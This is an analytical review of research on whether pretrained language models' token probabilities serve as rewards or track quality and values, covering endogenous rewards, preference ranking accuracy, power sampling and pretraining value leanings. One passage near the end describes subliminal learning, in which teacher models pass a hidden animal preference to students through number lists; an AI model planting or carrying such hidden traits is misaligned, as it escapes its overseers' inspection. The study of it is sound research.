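where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. This is the softmax function again, so a language model's scores, or logits, can serve as soft Q-values. Li and colleagues show that next-token training solves the same mathematical problem as one form of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out from an expert's behaviour which reward the expert was pursuing.

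The next step recovers the reward for each token. Let V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, b), which represents the value of having reached the text s. Since a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracting the latter leaves the reward. This is the inverse Bellman step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the text with a added. When these rewards are summed over a whole continuation, each intermediate V occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. If the value after the last token is zero, then

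total reward = ln (probability of the continuation) + V(prompt)

The earlier example with "So long and thanks for" shows the cancellation. The score of "all" was 1.2. If V is 2 after "all", the reward for "all" is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Since "the" has probability 0.77 at that point, its score is 2 − 0.26 = 1.74, which is also its reward. The two rewards add up to 0.94. Apart from rounding, this equals the log-probability of "all the", −1.08, plus V for the prompt, 2.01.

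V(prompt) is the same for every continuation of a given prompt, so the total reward ranks those continuations in the same order as their probabilities do. In the email, A comes first, then B, then C. Li and colleagues explain that a response that occurs often in the training data receives a higher reward. So whatever makes probability a poor guide to quality, such as common mistakes, competing wordings and length, affects this reward just as much.

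If a developer tuned a model with its own log-probabilities as the reward, then by the tilting formula each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. No value of β changes the order of the continuations. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. These match the earlier result of sampling among the three at a temperature of 0.5.

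Li and colleagues also apply their formula to a common way of grading answers, which is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. But the answer is now part of the prompt, so V(prompt) differs between answers and no longer cancels when they are compared. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that the probability of "Yes" is a useful grade. It may still be one, but that depends on how the model continues questions about quality, as with the earlier question about which email reply is most useful.

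Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Their result depends only on the softmax, so it also holds for a network with random weights, whose reward would favour whatever gibberish the network made most probable. The existence of such a reward is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about quality, let alone that it has a goal. Any meaning the reward has comes from the text the model learned from.

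### Writers as experts

Li and colleagues make this connection by assuming that the people who wrote the text were near-optimal for some true reward, meaning that the probability of their writing a continuation grows exponentially with its true reward. Any set of frequencies satisfies this assumption if the true reward is defined as the logarithm of the frequency, but then the claim is circular.

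If the true reward is something else, such as usefulness, the assumption is very strong. When 50 per cent of people write A and 20 per cent write C, it implies that A is more useful than C by 0.92 points (the logarithm of 2.5), even if the totals in the table really are wrong. More generally, it implies that a common mistake is better than a correct statement that fewer people write. The assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning demonstrations, because the people who write them are trying to produce good responses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning at that stage.

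Web text also comes from people with conflicting aims, like the film's admirers and detractors in the earlier example. A reward fitted to both groups' writing describes the mixture and may not match what any one person values.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the reward depends on whom the prompt describes. They used pairs of responses from four professional fields and placed a different instruction before the text for each field. On pairs from academic work, the favoured response received the higher reward 76.9 per cent of the time with the academic instruction and 30.4 per cent with the entertainment instruction. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a user can adjust the judge with a sentence. It also suggests that much of the ranking came from the prompt rather than from an intrinsic preference.

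They also prove that if a model is close to the expert writers, its reward will give nearly the same probability that one response is preferred to another as the true reward would. The two probabilities differ by at most half the number of tokens multiplied by ε, the largest error in any token's log-probability. But pretraining does little to correct errors on rare tokens, and if the model's probability for even one token is off by a factor of two, ε is at least 0.69. For a three-token response, the bound is then at least 1.04, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

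### Many rewards for the same model

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so we could not identify the writers' true reward even from a model that copied them perfectly. Li and colleagues concede this, so they make no claim about the absolute size of the reward.

In the "all the" example, raising every score after "all" by 5 changes the reward for each word but not the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. V at that point rises from 2 to 7, so the reward for "all" falls from −0.8 to −5.8 and the reward for "the" rises from 1.74 to 6.74. Their total is still 0.94. Both sets of scores give the same loss, so training on next-token prediction cannot distinguish them.

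Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, argue that the ambiguity disappears in language models. They reason that the softmax makes the probabilities at each position add up to one, which fixes the level of the scores and leaves a unique reward. This seems mistaken, because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to one whatever the level of the scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe this level as a free parameter, and *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) uses that freedom to give the level a second purpose in training. Chen and colleagues call their reward the unique one of minimal size. A rule that picks the smallest reward would indeed single one out, but the rule would be the researchers' choice and would be little evidence of what the writers wanted.

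According to the paper's proof, the term that the method adds to the endogenous reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. More than one reward must therefore fit the same behaviour.

Chen and colleagues agree that a reward read from probabilities measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, and that likely reasoning is not always valid. They call this mimetic bias. To counter it, they draw 64 solutions to each problem and keep those whose final answer passes a check. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the endogenous reward raised success on a set of mathematics problems from 46.2 to 53.9 per cent, and their method raised it to 65.2. The check adds outside information about correctness, so the model's own probabilities cannot account for all of the larger gain.

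### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better. The endogenous reward picked the better response 70.2 per cent of the time. Skywork-Reward, the best of the trained reward models they list, scored 70.1 per cent.

| Share of better responses picked (%) | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|
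| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 |
| Hardest pairs | 49.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 70.2 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward has a tiny overall lead because of its chat score, and it trails in the other three subjects. On the hardest pairs, both methods did no better than guessing. The overall figure also depends on how the scores are averaged, since the mean of the four subject scores is 71.5 for the endogenous reward.

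The probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had further training to follow instructions. By the tilting formula, tuning a model on a reward r adds r/β and a constant to its log-probabilities. If any of this model's training rewarded responses that people liked, its probabilities already contain some of that reward. Li and colleagues don't report a score for the pretrained version, so their result cannot show that pretraining alone was enough.

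They also weighted the tokens instead of using the plain sum from the derivation. The first token of each response had full weight, and the weight fell by 7 per cent with each further token until it reached a minimum of 0.03 at the fiftieth. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 49 account for about half of the total weight. This limits the disadvantage of long responses, but the values of V no longer cancel. With weights of 1 and 0.93, "all the" scores 0.82 when V after "all" is 2 and 0.47 when it is 7, although its probability is the same. The tested score therefore depends partly on the level of the logits, which next-token training does not determine. It may have worked better than log-probability would, but the proof doesn't explain why.

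In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, so the training did not use an answer key. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 on Minerva.

A model can become more accurate this way without any new information about correctness. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers to a problem. Squaring and rescaling these raises the first to 0.78 and lowers the second to 0.20. Training a model on its own probabilities therefore helps with problems where the most probable answer is right and hurts with the others. A second round is unlikely to help further, since Li and colleagues show that it would change nothing in their theory.

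The weights in this experiment make that explanation incomplete. Each token counted for 5 per cent less than the one before, this time with no minimum, so the first sixty tokens carried about 95 per cent of the weight. In a solution of 300 tokens, the final answer would have almost no direct effect on the reward. The training may have mainly changed how the model begins a solution. In the one example that Li and colleagues print, the original model starts writing Python code, makes up the program's output and never reaches an answer, while the trained model factorises the equation and solves it. Losing a habit like this could raise the scores even if right answers earned no more reward than wrong ones. Training a copy of the model on random rewards would help to settle the question, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

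### Why these rewards transfer less well

A language model can be turned into a reward model in two ways using human comparisons of responses. An explicit reward model adds a small component that maps the network's internal representation of a response to a score. An implicit one, as in DPO, scores a response by the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and its starting point assign to it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why the implicit kind often ranks new responses less accurately, even with the same training data and loss.

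One suggestion was that an implicit reward model is harder to train because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B, a small pretrained model, told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, even though it could not produce any correct routes itself. The explicit model was right 98.0 per cent of the time.

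Because the reward is a log-ratio, it can clearly separate two routes that the model will practically never write. If training raises a correct route's probability from one in a billion to seven in a billion and leaves an incorrect route's at one in a billion, the correct route gets a clearly higher reward. It could rank first even if it remained the less probable of the two.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to implicit models' dependence on exact tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise the reward of another that says the same thing in different words, and may even lower it. An explicit model computes reward from the internal representation, where responses with similar meanings can be close together. In experiments with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit models usually ranked responses more accurately than implicit ones,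 both on text like the training data and on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so their disadvantage does not extend to all unfamiliar material.

These models had all been trained on comparisons, whereas a pretrained model has not. But a pretrained model's log-probabilities depend on exact wording in the same way, so using them as a reward would give "Sorry, no" the highest score in the earlier invitation example.

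## Whether pretrained probabilities match human choices and correct answers

A pretrained model's probabilities depend on wording, length and how often people say a thing, but they could still agree with people's judgements often enough to be a rough guide to quality. Researchers test this on pairs of responses that people have already compared. A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

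### Seven pretrained models and people's choices

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of open models on 1,000 examples sampled from each dataset. Seven of the models, all old and small by current standards, had only been pretrained: GPT-2, Pythia in two sizes (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), and versions of Llama 2, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters each.

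The datasets record different kinds of choice. For Anthropic's helpfulness data, crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies. Stanford Human Preferences pairs Reddit comments and counts the later one as preferred if it got more upvotes. In AlpacaFarm, several raters judged each pair. Synthetic Instruct consists of machine-written responses. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 ranked four responses to each prompt.

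Chen and colleagues scored every response both by its full probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and by its average log-probability per token, which corrects for length. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the seven pretrained models.

| Dataset | Chance (%) | Corrected for length (%) | Full probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test set | 50 | 49.9–52.9 | 45.5–46.5 |
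| AlpacaFarm | 50 | 49.8–53.6 | 40.2–42.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 50 | 40.6–44.9 | 23.5–24.8 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | 50 | 56.3–58.1 | 35.1–35.6 |
| Synthetic Instruct | 50 | 81.5–93.6 | 65.9–78.2 |
| UltraFeedback, all four in order | 4.2 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.4–1.7 |

On a sample of 1,000 pairs, a coin toss would usually score between 47 and 53 per cent. With the correction for length, all seven models score in that range on Anthropic's test set, so the results give no sign that they rank the preferred reply higher. Without the correction, they score worse than a coin toss on every set of human choices.

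Length probably explains most of this. Chen and colleagues point out that the preferred response is usually longer, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. The full-probability scores also barely differ between models. On the Reddit test set, GPT-2 scores 23.9 per cent and Gemma, a far more capable model, scores 24.2. We would expect a larger difference if the scores reflected what each model had learned about good comments. Always picking the shorter comment might give about the same score.

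Chen and colleagues doubt that length-corrected probabilities have much practical meaning, because nobody knows how to generate text in proportion to them. The corrected scores also give unstable results. On Reddit comments, every model scores below chance on the test set and above chance on the training set. Memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-2 is older than the dataset and has the same gap (40.6 per cent on the test set against 56.9 per cent on the training set). The two samples of comments probably differ in some other way.

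Synthetic Instruct is the exception, with accuracies of up to 93.6 per cent. One plausible reason is that many of its rejected responses are bad text. If a response is garbled or ignores the question, people dislike it and a model assigns it a low probability. A pretrained model may therefore separate competent text from incompetent text quite well but be of little use for predicting which of two competent replies people will prefer.

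The results for UltraFeedback are below chance even with the correction for length. They are hard to interpret because a model gets credit only if it puts all four responses in the right order, which tied ratings would make impossible. Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to questions from Stack Exchange. With the correction, the seven models ordered all the answers correctly for 28.3 to 33.0 per cent of questions, but how good that is depends on how many answers each question had.

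### How raters' votes combine with the starting model

Chen and colleagues found that preference tuning mostly doesn't fix these rankings, although it trains a model on exactly this kind of choice. On AlpacaFarm, four tuned models scored 53 to 54 per cent with the correction for length and 40 to 42 per cent without it. Llama 2 scored 53.0 per cent with the correction and 42.1 per cent without it before tuning, and its chat version scored 53 and 40 per cent.

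One reason is the KL penalty, which ties the tuned model to the reference model. Suppose a share a of raters prefer response w to response l. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that this share depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

a / (1 − a) = exp(r(w) − r(l))

The tilting formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). Dividing the result for w by the result for l gives the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for perfect tuning:

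q(w) / q(l) = [q₀(w) / q₀(l)] × [a / (1 − a)]^(1/β)

Here q₀ is the reference model and q is the tuned one. The raters' odds are raised to the power 1/β, so a smaller β gives the raters more influence.

For example, suppose the reference model makes the preferred response 100 times less probable than the other one, and β is 0.1. If 60 per cent of raters prefer it, their odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. The preferred response is then 58/100, or 0.58, times as probable as the other in the tuned model, so it is still the less probable of the two. If 70 per cent prefer it, the odds are 2.33, the tenth power is about 4,800, and the preferred response becomes 48 times as probable as the other. The order changes at a majority of just over 61 per cent when β is 0.1, but only above 99 per cent when β is 1.

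A larger majority may be needed when the replies differ in length. The careful reply in an earlier example was about 350 million times less probable than the curt one. At β = 0.1, perfect tuning would make it the more probable reply only if at least 88 per cent of raters preferred it.

The penalty isn't the main obstacle, though. AlpacaFarm includes the individual votes of four raters, so Chen and colleagues could calculate what perfect tuning would achieve. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10. For the median value, the four models would have ranked 93 to 99 per cent of pairs correctly by full probability. They actually ranked 40 to 42 per cent correctly. The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a response as almost certain to be preferred if all four raters chose it. If 70 per cent of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it about a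 quarter of the time. But that could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

Most of the gap seems to come from stopping training far short of the optimum. In DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, and Chen and colleagues prove how far a pair's loss must fall before the model ranks its two responses correctly. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.49 for a pair that the reference model gets wrong by a factor of 100, and 0.13 for the careful and curt replies. The average loss can fall substantially without any misordered pair reaching its threshold, because training can also lower the loss by making the preferred response even more likely relative to the other in pairs that are already ranked correctly.

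When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's data, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on the preferred responses alone did not raise ranking accuracy much either. Chen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since such training contains no information about how the rejected responses compare.

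A model with low ranking accuracy may still write well, because the test uses responses that somebody else wrote, and the model might never produce either of them. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of cases in which a GPT-4-based judge prefers the model's own response to a baseline. Both rose early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The ranking accuracy of pretrained models is therefore evidence of how they order given texts, and much weaker evidence of how well they would write.

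### A weak lean towards what people like

Newer and larger models do somewhat better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested five pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four datasets. The preferred response had the higher probability in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, and this percentage was generally higher for larger models.

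That is clearly above chance for samples of this size, but it doesn't purely measure agreement with people, because GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset and another mixed human and machine judgements. The description of the test also includes no correction for length, and correcting for length made a large difference in the 2024 results.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then asked whether the more probable response also had the higher helpfulness score. They measured probability by the average log-probability per token under two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The statistical model was

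P(first response is rated more helpful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w × d))

where d is the first response's average log-probability minus the second's. If probability had nothing to do with helpfulness, the weight w would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07.

Two responses in these pairs typically differ by about 0.6 nats per token (one standard deviation). When the difference is that large, the more probable response has a 59 per cent chance of being the more helpful one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, Zhang and colleagues found slightly lower weights of 0.46 and 0.49.

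They interpret this as typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. If raters have this bias, tuning a model on their choices will make its most typical responses still more probable, even when others are just as good.

The data fit that interpretation, but also others. Responses with equal correctness scores can still differ in clarity or organisation. A well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case raters would be rewarding quality rather than familiarity. Length, which the regression does not include, may also play a part. The model predicts later words from more context, so a longer response can have a higher average log-probability, and raters often like longer responses. Whatever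 the reason, raters tend slightly to choose the more probable of equally correct answers.

This finding is compatible with the poor rankings of 2024. If the differences in log-probability follow a bell curve, a weight of this size implies a ranking accuracy of about 57 per cent. The much smaller pretrained models that Chen and colleagues tested scored up to 53.6 per cent on AlpacaFarm with the correction for length. Nearly 7,000 pairs are enough to establish a weak tendency beyond reasonable doubt, though it would be hard to detect in 1,000. The scores of 40 per cent and below come from full probabilities, where length can easily outweigh an advantage this small.

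### Making probable answers more probable

Mathematics and programming problems offer a clearer standard than raters' opinions because a program can check the answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used such problems to test whether a pretrained model answers better when its more probable responses become even more probable.

Without using an answer key, they raised the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaled the results. A response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Perfect tuning on the model's own log-probabilities, described earlier, would have the same effect at β = 1/3.

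This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. In an earlier example, 60 per cent of replies began with "I" and continued in ten equally common ways, while the single word "Thanks" made up 36 per cent of all replies. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word is "I" 69 per cent of the time, because the program squares only the probabilities of the first words, "I" and "Thanks". Squaring the probabilities of whole replies gives 0.13 for "Thanks" and 0.036 for the ten longer replies together, so about 78 per cent of replies would begin with "Thanks". Karan and Du argue that taking later tokens into account in this way should help with reasoning, where a likely first step can lead only to unlikely continuations.

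Calculating the sharpened probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible response. Karan and Du instead approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probability of two responses. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
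3. The program compares the sharpened probabilities of the two versions, allowing for how likely the model was to propose each one. It always accepts a rewrite that compares favourably, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't.
4. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block.

The procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows results for the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the model's scores after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers.

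| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 7.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers. The last gives a win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which also acted as the judge.

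Favouring probable responses made the model much more accurate in mathematics and programming, and lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of the gain. On GPQA, the gain over ordinary sampling was eight of the 198 questions, which could be luck. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from the same family, improved from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent on MATH500 and by 11 points on GPQA. Karan and Du also list Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as a base model, but it was further trained to follow instructions, so its results are weak evidence about pretraining.

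*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, concludes that continuations tend to be correct more often when a pretrained model assigns them higher probability. Its evidence is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on reasoning that was already probable. This mainly shows that correct solutions are often probable. Probable text could still be incorrect most of the time, because reinforcement learning may make much of the previously probable text less probable.

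### The most probable responses are too short

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of compute. With a high exponent, Karan and Du's method rarely accepts a rewrite unless it is more probable than the old version, so it behaves like a search for more probable text that begins from the starting text.

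A faster method has a similar limitation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, which makes it 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial responses, only about eight still had much weight after 64 tokens. By the end, the remaining responses had only six different beginnings among them.

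Talwar and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They drew several responses at a low temperature and kept the most probable one. These are their results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. The scores for ordinary sampling differ from Karan and Du's, perhaps because Talwar and colleagues allowed only about half as many tokens per response.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 |
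| One response at low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| Several, keeping the highest full probability | 62.6 | 32.2 |
| Several, keeping the highest average per token | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |

In mathematics, choosing by full probability was no better than taking a single response, but choosing by average log-probability per token added four points. A pretrained model's log-probabilities therefore contain some information about which solution is right, but differences in length obscure it when solutions are ranked by full probability, as they did with human choices.

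To see what the sharpened distribution looks like, they trained models to match it directly, using the model's own log-probability as the reward and raising the exponent in stages from 1.5 to 4. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B began producing responses too short to be useful, and the researchers could not report a score for it. They explain that a model that follows the sharpened distribution will produce short responses, because those have high probabilities. The approximate samplers avoid this only because they do not fully reach that distribution.

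The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B didn't collapse. It reached 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, the best results of any method Talwar and colleagues tried with that model. They suggest that it had already learned from chat training how long a response should be. If so, probability became a better guide to correctness partly because chat training had removed the worst effect of length.

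### Why probable solutions are often right

Part of the gain from sharpening comes from avoiding slips in ordinary sampling, which can make a model look much less able than it is. Responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens on MATH500. If each token carried a 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake, a model that knew how to solve every problem would still get only about 55 per cent right. Sampling at a low temperature almost eliminates tokens this improbable. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, however. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharpening changes the probabilities mainly at a few clustered points where the model is unsure how to continue.

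How probability is divided among the wrong answers also matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong answers 0.1. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases the right answer's probability to 98 per cent. If a single wrong answer has the whole remaining 0.6, the same operation reduces the right answer's probability to 16 per cent. Ordinary sampling would be right 40 per cent of the time in both cases.

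Competition mathematics and programming are probably closer to the first case, since a calculation or program can go wrong in many ways, each giving a different result. Krestnikov's experiments with small models also suggest this, because the models favoured correct solutions when the errors were random but not when the errors followed one consistent rule. A multiple-choice test such as GPQA offers only a few wrong options, so mistakes are spread over fewer answers, which may partly explain its smaller gains.

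Sharpening can still fail when errors are scattered, because it works on complete strings. If a model can reach the right answer by ten different routes and a wrong answer by only one, the wrong answer may come out ahead, just as "Thanks" overtook the ten longer replies. This is another case of surface-form competition, here between whole solutions rather than short phrases.

### Calibration on correctness

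A model is calibrated on correctness if its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. Pretraining pushes a model towards a different kind of calibration, in which tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next 70 per cent of the time.

In an answer key, predicting the next token amounts to predicting the correct answer, because the answer given is nearly always correct. A probability of 0.7 then reflects the model's limited knowledge, and more training could raise the probability. In a discussion forum, the same probability may only mean that 70 per cent of writers give that answer. Pretrained probabilities should therefore be better calibrated on correctness when the text looks like an exam with its solutions than when it looks like a conversation.

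Calibration also differs from accuracy. If each of four options were right equally often, a model that gave each one 25 per cent on every question would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than random guessing.

Sharpening can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. For example, if a calibrated model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on many questions, random sampling is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the more probable answer 0.97 and increases accuracy to 69 per cent. But that answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time, so its new probability is much too high. Benchmark gains from sharpening therefore don't show whether the original model was well calibrated.

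### Common falsehoods and open-ended requests

When a misconception is widely shared, wrong answers tend to agree, and a pretrained model may rank the misconception above the truth. Sharpening the model's distribution then makes the misconception even more likely, unless the text before the question suggests a careful source, such as an encyclopaedia entry about popular errors.

Asking a model a question many times and taking the most common answer has the same weakness. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) cites evidence that repeated responses can settle on a stable but incorrect consensus. Agreement between samples from one model shows that the model gives an answer high probability, which we could have read directly from its probabilities. Such agreement is much weaker evidence of truth than agreement between people who worked independently.

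The link between probability and quality is even weaker for the many requests that have no single correct answer. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts include requests for film reviews and recommendations, low temperature reduced the win rate of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1 to 5.3 per cent, while sharpened sampling raised it to 8.6 per cent, although both methods favour probable text. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature raised the win rate from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent, and sharpened sampling raised it to 2.9 per cent. These changes are small and come from one automated judge, and they give little reason to think that a pretrained model's most probable reply to an open-ended request is also its best.

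## Whether pretrained models lean towards particular values

No program can check a language model's answers to open-ended questions about what is good or lovable, so researchers look for patterns in the answers. A pattern might come from how often people write such answers, from the character the prompt implies, or from a stable disposition of the model. Most experiments can rule out only some of these explanations.

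### Completing a sentence about a favourite

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* ranks 46 animals by the average probability that small pretrained models give their names after openings such as "My favorite animal is the". The 46 were chosen from 98 candidates because their names are single tokens. "Dog" came first or second in every Pythia model tested, and "dog" and "elephant" were the top two in the OLMo models.

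These leanings were weak. The six animals chosen for the Pythia experiments had probabilities between 0.11 and 1.24 per cent in the models with 160 million parameters. The two chosen for OLMo had probabilities between 1.69 and 3.81 per cent, so even the most likely animal would appear in only about one completion in 26. The ranking also leaves out more than half of the candidates because of how the models split their names into tokens, which is unrelated to how well liked the candidates are.

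The stronger preferences in the study came from further training. In one experiment, the researchers had another model write thousands of documents in the style of web pages, encyclopaedia articles and forum posts, which mentioned in passing that people love bears more than other animals. They told it not to write lines like "My favorite animal is...". After the researchers trained pretrained models on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss, the models favoured "bear" after first-person openings. Statements about other people's tastes had changed how the models completed what looks like a report of the speaker's own taste, as we would expect if the completion reflects a regularity of the training text.

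A model can also come to favour something through training on text that never mentions it. In one experiment, researchers trained teacher models to favour an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained student models on 10,000 of these lists. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training text, only 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. In Pythia, lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect.

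The largest effects across different models often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so effects in practice may be smaller. Still, these effects make it harder to trace where a pretrained model's preferences come from. If its training text includes other models' writing, searching for sentences about bears might not reveal why the model prefers bears.

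### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested for leanings towards broader values. They began with ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test, each built from a version of Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. In earlier work, the group had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

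To check whether this held more generally, they wrote 54 versions of the question. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes such as "of all time" instead of "ever". The answers were nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

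Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to the "best thing" questions, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the "worst thing" questions. The average differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61 per cent of the time.

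The labels "agency" and "communion" describe only how the families differ from each other. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

Reward models have had a great deal of later training, so the test of the pretrained models matters most for the question of intrinsic preferences. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their log-probability in the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B after each of the 54 questions. They found the same pattern, including the reversal. They tested whether the gap between the models depended on both the kind of word and the kind of question, which gave F(1,208) = 43.2 for the pretrained models and F = 58.3 for their instruction-tuned versions. F compares an effect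 with the scatter between prompts, and it would be about 1 if there were no effect.

### Why the reversal matters

After questions about the worst thing, the pretrained Llama ranked agency words lower than Gemma did. If Llama's training text had simply used these words more often than Gemma's did, Llama would tend to give them a higher probability after any question, including those. Comparing the two kinds of question removes any effect that raises a word's probability equally after both.

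Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, trained small models on numbers written out in words, so that they knew the true frequency of each number. The models overestimated the probability of numbers such as "one", which often occur inside longer ones such as "one hundred and nine". Something similar could raise the probability of a noun that often occurs in longer phrases, and someone who tested a model with only "best thing" questions might mistake this for a liking.

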